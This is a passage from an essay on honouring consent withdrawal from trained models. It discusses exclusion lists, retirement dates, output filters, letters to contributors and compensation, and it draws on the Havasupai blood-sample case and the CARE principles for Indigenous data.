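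Developers may wrongly treat being open about the limits of withdrawal as a substitute for their other obligations. Caulfield reports the argument that researchers needn't design a study to allow more complete withdrawal if participants knew the limits when they joined. This is partly right, because a contributor who freely agreed that a model would keep her data's influence until 2030 can't complain in 2029 that it still does.

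But some people can't freely refuse. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people who build AI, research it, campaign about it or supply its data. One was a volunteer moderator on a website whose text goes into language models. She knew this and disliked it, but thought she could only leave a community she cared about or accept the training. A former data worker said that most of her colleagues skipped long consent documents because they were paid by the task and had no time to read. Twelve interviews can't show how common such cases are, but the moderator was well informed and it didn't help her. A biobank volunteer can refuse without losing anything, while a patient may have only one hospital nearby. Explaining the limits clearly doesn't reduce the hospital's other duties to that patient.

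Advance disclosure also comes too late for people who joined before anyone planned to train a model. Caulfield wants biobanks to send participants regular updates about new research so they can leave if they dislike it.

### Remembering people in order to leave them out

A developer that can't fully remove a contributor's record from a trained model can usually still keep it out of later models. That is part of what she asked for, so it hardly counts as a substitute for removal. Awkwardly, the developer has to keep some information that identifies her so that it can exclude her record.

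A biobank can find a participant's data when she withdraws only if it has kept the link between her name and her code. According to Caulfield, some ethicists would keep these links for longer so that people can withdraw more fully, although this reduces privacy for every participant. UK Biobank would have to keep 500,000 links so that the roughly 2,000 people who have fully withdrawn could do so.

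After she leaves, the developer could store a hash, a short code calculated from her patient number, instead of the number itself. But a ten-digit number has at most 10 billion possible values, so a thief with the list could calculate the code for each one and see which matched. A better method includes a secret key held by the biobank in the calculation. Someone who stole only the developer's list would then learn how many people had left but not who they were.

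People who want the organisation to forget them may object even to a coded entry on an exclusion list. The biobank can let them choose total erasure instead, with a warning that their record might come back through another hospital. Whoever keeps the list should use it only for exclusion, and LifeGene's study of why people leave goes further than that.

### Setting a date for the model to retire

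If contributors agreed to a model staying in use for its normal lifetime, they should be able to find out when that lifetime ends. Without a date, "until we replace it" may mean decades. The wait depends on how often the developer replaces its models. If people withdraw consent at a steady rate, the average wait is six months for a model used for one year and two and a half years for a model used for five.

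This means the developer has to train and test a replacement on schedule, even if the old model still works. For the old model to count as retired, the developer must not start the new model from its weights, train the new model on its outputs, or sell the old one to a poorer health system. Porter and colleagues recommend that hospitals be able to go back to an earlier version when an update fails its checks. That protects patients, but a "retired" model could then return to service years later. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the old version for a fixed period, such as six months, and then delete it.

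The best argument against a fixed date is that patients may suffer if the replacement is late or performs worse. The developer should be able to ask for more time for that reason, but someone else, such as the biobank's oversight committee, should decide whether to grant it and set any new date, because contributors can't rely on a date that the developer can move whenever it likes.

### Filtering what the model produces

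An output suppression filter checks each question for blocked names or phrases, passes questions without them to the model, and checks the answer before anyone sees it. If it finds a match, it withholds the answer or cuts out the passage. The filter is fast and cheap to run, and it may prevent most of the harm to someone whose details a chatbot keeps repeating.

Like the exclusion list, the filter works only if the developer stores the person's name or a code for it. Codes don't fully protect the person, because anyone can type in names, see which ones the system blocks, and conclude that those people asked the developer to block them. The filter also blocks everybody else with the same name, and it misses misspellings and descriptions such as "the only dentist in the village". The developer can make it more accurate by adding the person's town and occupation, but that means storing more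 data about someone who has withdrawn consent.

For medical models, an output filter is often either intrusive or useless. De-identified records contain no names, so the filter would have to look for a particular combination of diagnoses and dates, and the developer would have to keep the withdrawn history to compare. The filter has nothing to block if a model produces only a probability of heart disease, because such a model never outputs anyone's record.

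A filter fails once the weights are public, because it is a separate program on the developer's computers and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. Even if the developer includes the filter in the download, users can delete it.

A filter can also hide that the developer has done nothing else, so an auditor should test the model with the filter switched off. A filter makes sense as a stopgap until the developer retrains the model, but a developer that relies on one permanently should tell the contributor that the weights haven't changed.

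### Giving the contributor an account

A contributor who knows what the developer couldn't do can complain to a regulator, warn relatives or join others who are leaving. Porter and colleagues set out a hospital procedure that begins with logging the request and identifying every affected model, and ends with updating the audit log, publishing release notes and closing the case. They want clinicians to be able to understand the notes, but the procedure doesn't include writing to the patient who made the request.

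In the letter, the developer should name the models that used her record, give a date for anything still to be done, and admit what it can't do. Most of the work is keeping track of which data trained which model, which the developer needs to do for exclusion anyway. Fear that an honest letter will help her to sue is a poor reason not to send one, since it would help her only if she had a claim. A better reason is that some people who withdraw want no further contact, or share a home with someone who might open the letter. The developer should therefore ask people, when they withdraw, whether and how they want to hear from it.

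### Paying without buying the right to refuse

Most people who withdraw consent have lost nothing that a court could measure, so compensation for harm would rarely apply. Gardner mentions another ground, unjust enrichment, where the law requires someone to correct a transaction even though it involved no wrong. If a bank pays money into the wrong account, the account holder has done nothing wrong but has to give it back. A developer that trained with permission and keeps earning from the model after the permission has ended is in a somewhat similar position.

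Payments to individuals would usually be tiny. Suppose a model trained on 500,000 people's records earns £10 million a year. An equal split would give each person £20 a year, and even that would overstate the value of their data, because much of the model's value comes from the engineers and the computers.

Small payments are dangerous because they can make it cheaper for a developer to pay people who withdraw than to retrain the model. If retraining costs £100,000 and each person who leaves can be paid £20 instead, paying saves money as long as fewer than 5,000 people leave. At that rate, paying everyone who has fully withdrawn from UK Biobank would cost only about £40,000. Withdrawing consent would then make no difference to what the developer did. The payment would not amount to permission, just as a neighbour who left £20 on Bethany's doorstep every time he crossed her lawn would still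 be crossing it without her consent.

Payment should therefore be added to the developer's other duties, never replace them. It is most appropriate when the developer is at fault, such as when it misses its own deadline for retiring the model, and the amount should grow with the delay so that the developer doesn't gain by waiting. A share of the benefits, by contrast, should go to everyone who contributed, since paying only the people who withdraw would reward withdrawal. For example, a company could charge the health service that treats the volunteers less for the model. A participant who withdrew because of insurers may not want a share of the money insurers pay, and she should be able to decline it without losing anything else.

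### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

A dispute over blood samples shows what these duties can look like for a whole community. *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), an Arizona Court of Appeals decision, sets out the facts. In 1989 a member of the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live in the Grand Canyon, asked an anthropologist at Arizona State University to look into the tribe's high rate of diabetes. Between 1990 and 1992 researchers took blood from more than 200 members, and they soon concluded that genes didn't explain the disease. But they and others went on using the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the canyon.

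According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, all the Havasupai donors signed a form that allowed research on "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but believed they were helping to fight diabetes. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* reports instead that the researchers never sought their written consent. On either account, the Havasupai objected to uses they had never knowingly accepted, which is a stronger complaint than having changed their minds.

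In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's defence of a dissertation based on the samples and asked what permission he had. Two months later the tribe banished the university from its reservation. Lawyers for some of the members wrote that the university had not given them a full account of where the blood had gone, and that many of them were now afraid to visit a clinic. Their fear is good evidence for the duty to report, because it shows that not knowing was itself harmful.

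No court decided whether the research was wrongful. A judge dismissed the claims on procedural grounds, the appeal court revived them in 2008, and the parties settled in 2010. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology, the return of the blood, money for 41 individual plaintiffs and scholarships for members of the tribe. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) put the payment at $700,000, or about $17,000 per plaintiff if divided equally. Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case* reported that the university would also return the research data and fund a clinic and a high school. For the buildings, however, the joint statement includes only a promise to work with the tribe to find outside money.

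The university could return the blood, but nobody could recall the published papers and dissertations, just as nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. For the publications, the tribe received an apology and a share in future benefits. The university paid as well as returning the samples, so the money didn't buy it the right to keep them.

Removing the donors' names would not have prevented the harm. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that research can stigmatise a group if the samples are still labelled with the group's name, and a study of Havasupai migration needs only that label. One donor's withdrawal would have changed almost nothing, because the other samples would have supported the same conclusion.

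### Who can withdraw for a group

*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) explains that Indigenous data networks developed the principles because of concerns about later uses of data and the lack of benefit to the communities it came from. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. According to the University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* page, Indigenous peoples should benefit from their data and have authority over it. Those who work with the data must share how they use it to support the community, and the community's wellbeing must come first at every stage of the data's life. Use in a trained model is plausibly one of those stages. The principles therefore support a community's right to withdraw its data from a model, though they are not law.

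The CARE principles are less helpful in deciding who speaks for the community. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* page refers to both "Indigenous peoples and governing bodies", and these may disagree. A sensible starting point is that whoever had to give permission can withdraw it. The Havasupai tribal council had authorised the diabetes research in 1990, so it was the obvious body to end it. Developers should use the original agreement to name the body that can withdraw permission.

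In the Havasupai litigation, the tribe sued for itself and on behalf of its members, and 52 members also sued in their own names. A federal court dismissed the claims the tribe brought for its members but let it pursue its own claims. That fits the idea that a community and its members have separate complaints.

If a community member wants to withdraw but the council wants to stay, the developer should remove the member's data, because the council can give permission for the community but not for her. *An Integrative Review of the Barriers to Indigenous Peoples Participation in Biobanking* similarly argues that researchers should use information from Indigenous blood only for purposes that both the individual and the community agreed to.

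The case is harder when the council withdraws consent and a member wants to stay. She can release the developer only from what it owes her, and her record also contains information about her relatives and her people. The developer should therefore stop using her record for research on the Havasupai as a group. But it seems wrong for a council to forbid a woman with diabetes to join any medical study, so she could still take part as an individual in one that doesn't label or compare the group. This compromise is imperfect because her genes may reveal her ancestry even without a label.

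Withdrawal may also make a diabetes model less accurate for the community's own patients, including those who opposed withdrawing. Before the council votes, the developer should tell it how much accuracy it expects the model to lose, but the choice is still the council's.

Many groups have no governing body with the authority to withdraw every member's data. If a dataset holds the records of 200 patients with a rare disease, for example, a charity that 30 of them have joined has no authority to withdraw the records of the other 170. For such groups, the developer has to rely on individual requests and consider them together.

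### One withdrawal from start to finish

Suppose a company trains a model in January 2027 to detect heart disease, using scans from a biobank's volunteers. One volunteer withdraws in January 2029. The company explained in the consent form that it trains a new model from scratch every three years, and that testing and approval make extra versions impractical. The next training run is in January 2030, and the new model enters service that April. The company keeps the old model as a backup until October, then retires it.

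| Duty | Day 1, January 2029 | Next training run, January 2030 | Retirement, October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance disclosure | Check what the form promised, and honour anything that goes beyond this timetable | Update the form for new volunteers | Nothing further |
| Exclusion | Delete the company's copy of her record and add her code to the list | Check the data against the list and start from fresh weights | Keep the list for as long as the company collects data |
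| Retirement date | Confirm October 2030 | Begin testing the replacement | Delete the old model and its backups |
| Output suppression | None, if the model gives only a probability | None | Delete any filter entry |
| Report, if she wants one | Name the models that used her record and explain what will remain | Confirm that the run left her out | Confirm the deletion |
| Payment | None, if the company keeps to the terms she accepted | None | Pay if the retirement is late |

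On day 1, the company should test whether the model can reproduce her record before deleting its own copy, because it needs the record for the test. Until the company retires the old model, it may keep supplying the model to hospitals for diagnosis but shouldn't use it for a new purpose, such as pricing insurance. She waits 15 months for the new model to replace the old one and 21 months for the last copy to be deleted.

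If the test shows that the model can reproduce her scan, she shouldn't have to wait that long, because the company has deleted one copy of her data and kept another in the weights. On day 1, it should restrict the model to trusted hospital staff who see only the diagnosis, and add a filter if users can obtain anything more. It should also start retraining at once, regardless of its schedule. If it can't restrict access, it should suspend the model unless doing so would seriously harm patients. The January 2030 run then becomes an ordinary update, and the company should retire the old model as soon as a safe replacement is ready, without keeping it as a backup for another six months.

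If the company has published the weights but the model can't reproduce her record, the timetable still applies to the company's own copy. The company should take down the download on day 1, ask known users to switch to the new version when it is ready, and tell her plainly that other copies will remain in use. On the retirement date, it can delete only the copies it holds. If it published the weights after promising that she could withdraw completely, it made that promise impossible to keep, and it owes her an apology and probably some payment.

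If a model's weights are public and it can reproduce the scan of someone who has withdrawn consent, none of the substitutes for full removal gives her much protection. Anyone with the weights can run the model without a filter, and retraining protects her only from people who switch to the new version. The company should immediately tell her exactly what a stranger could extract and whether it could identify her, remove the download, and pay for any harm that follows. It should have tested what could be extracted before it published the weights, when it could still have kept them private.
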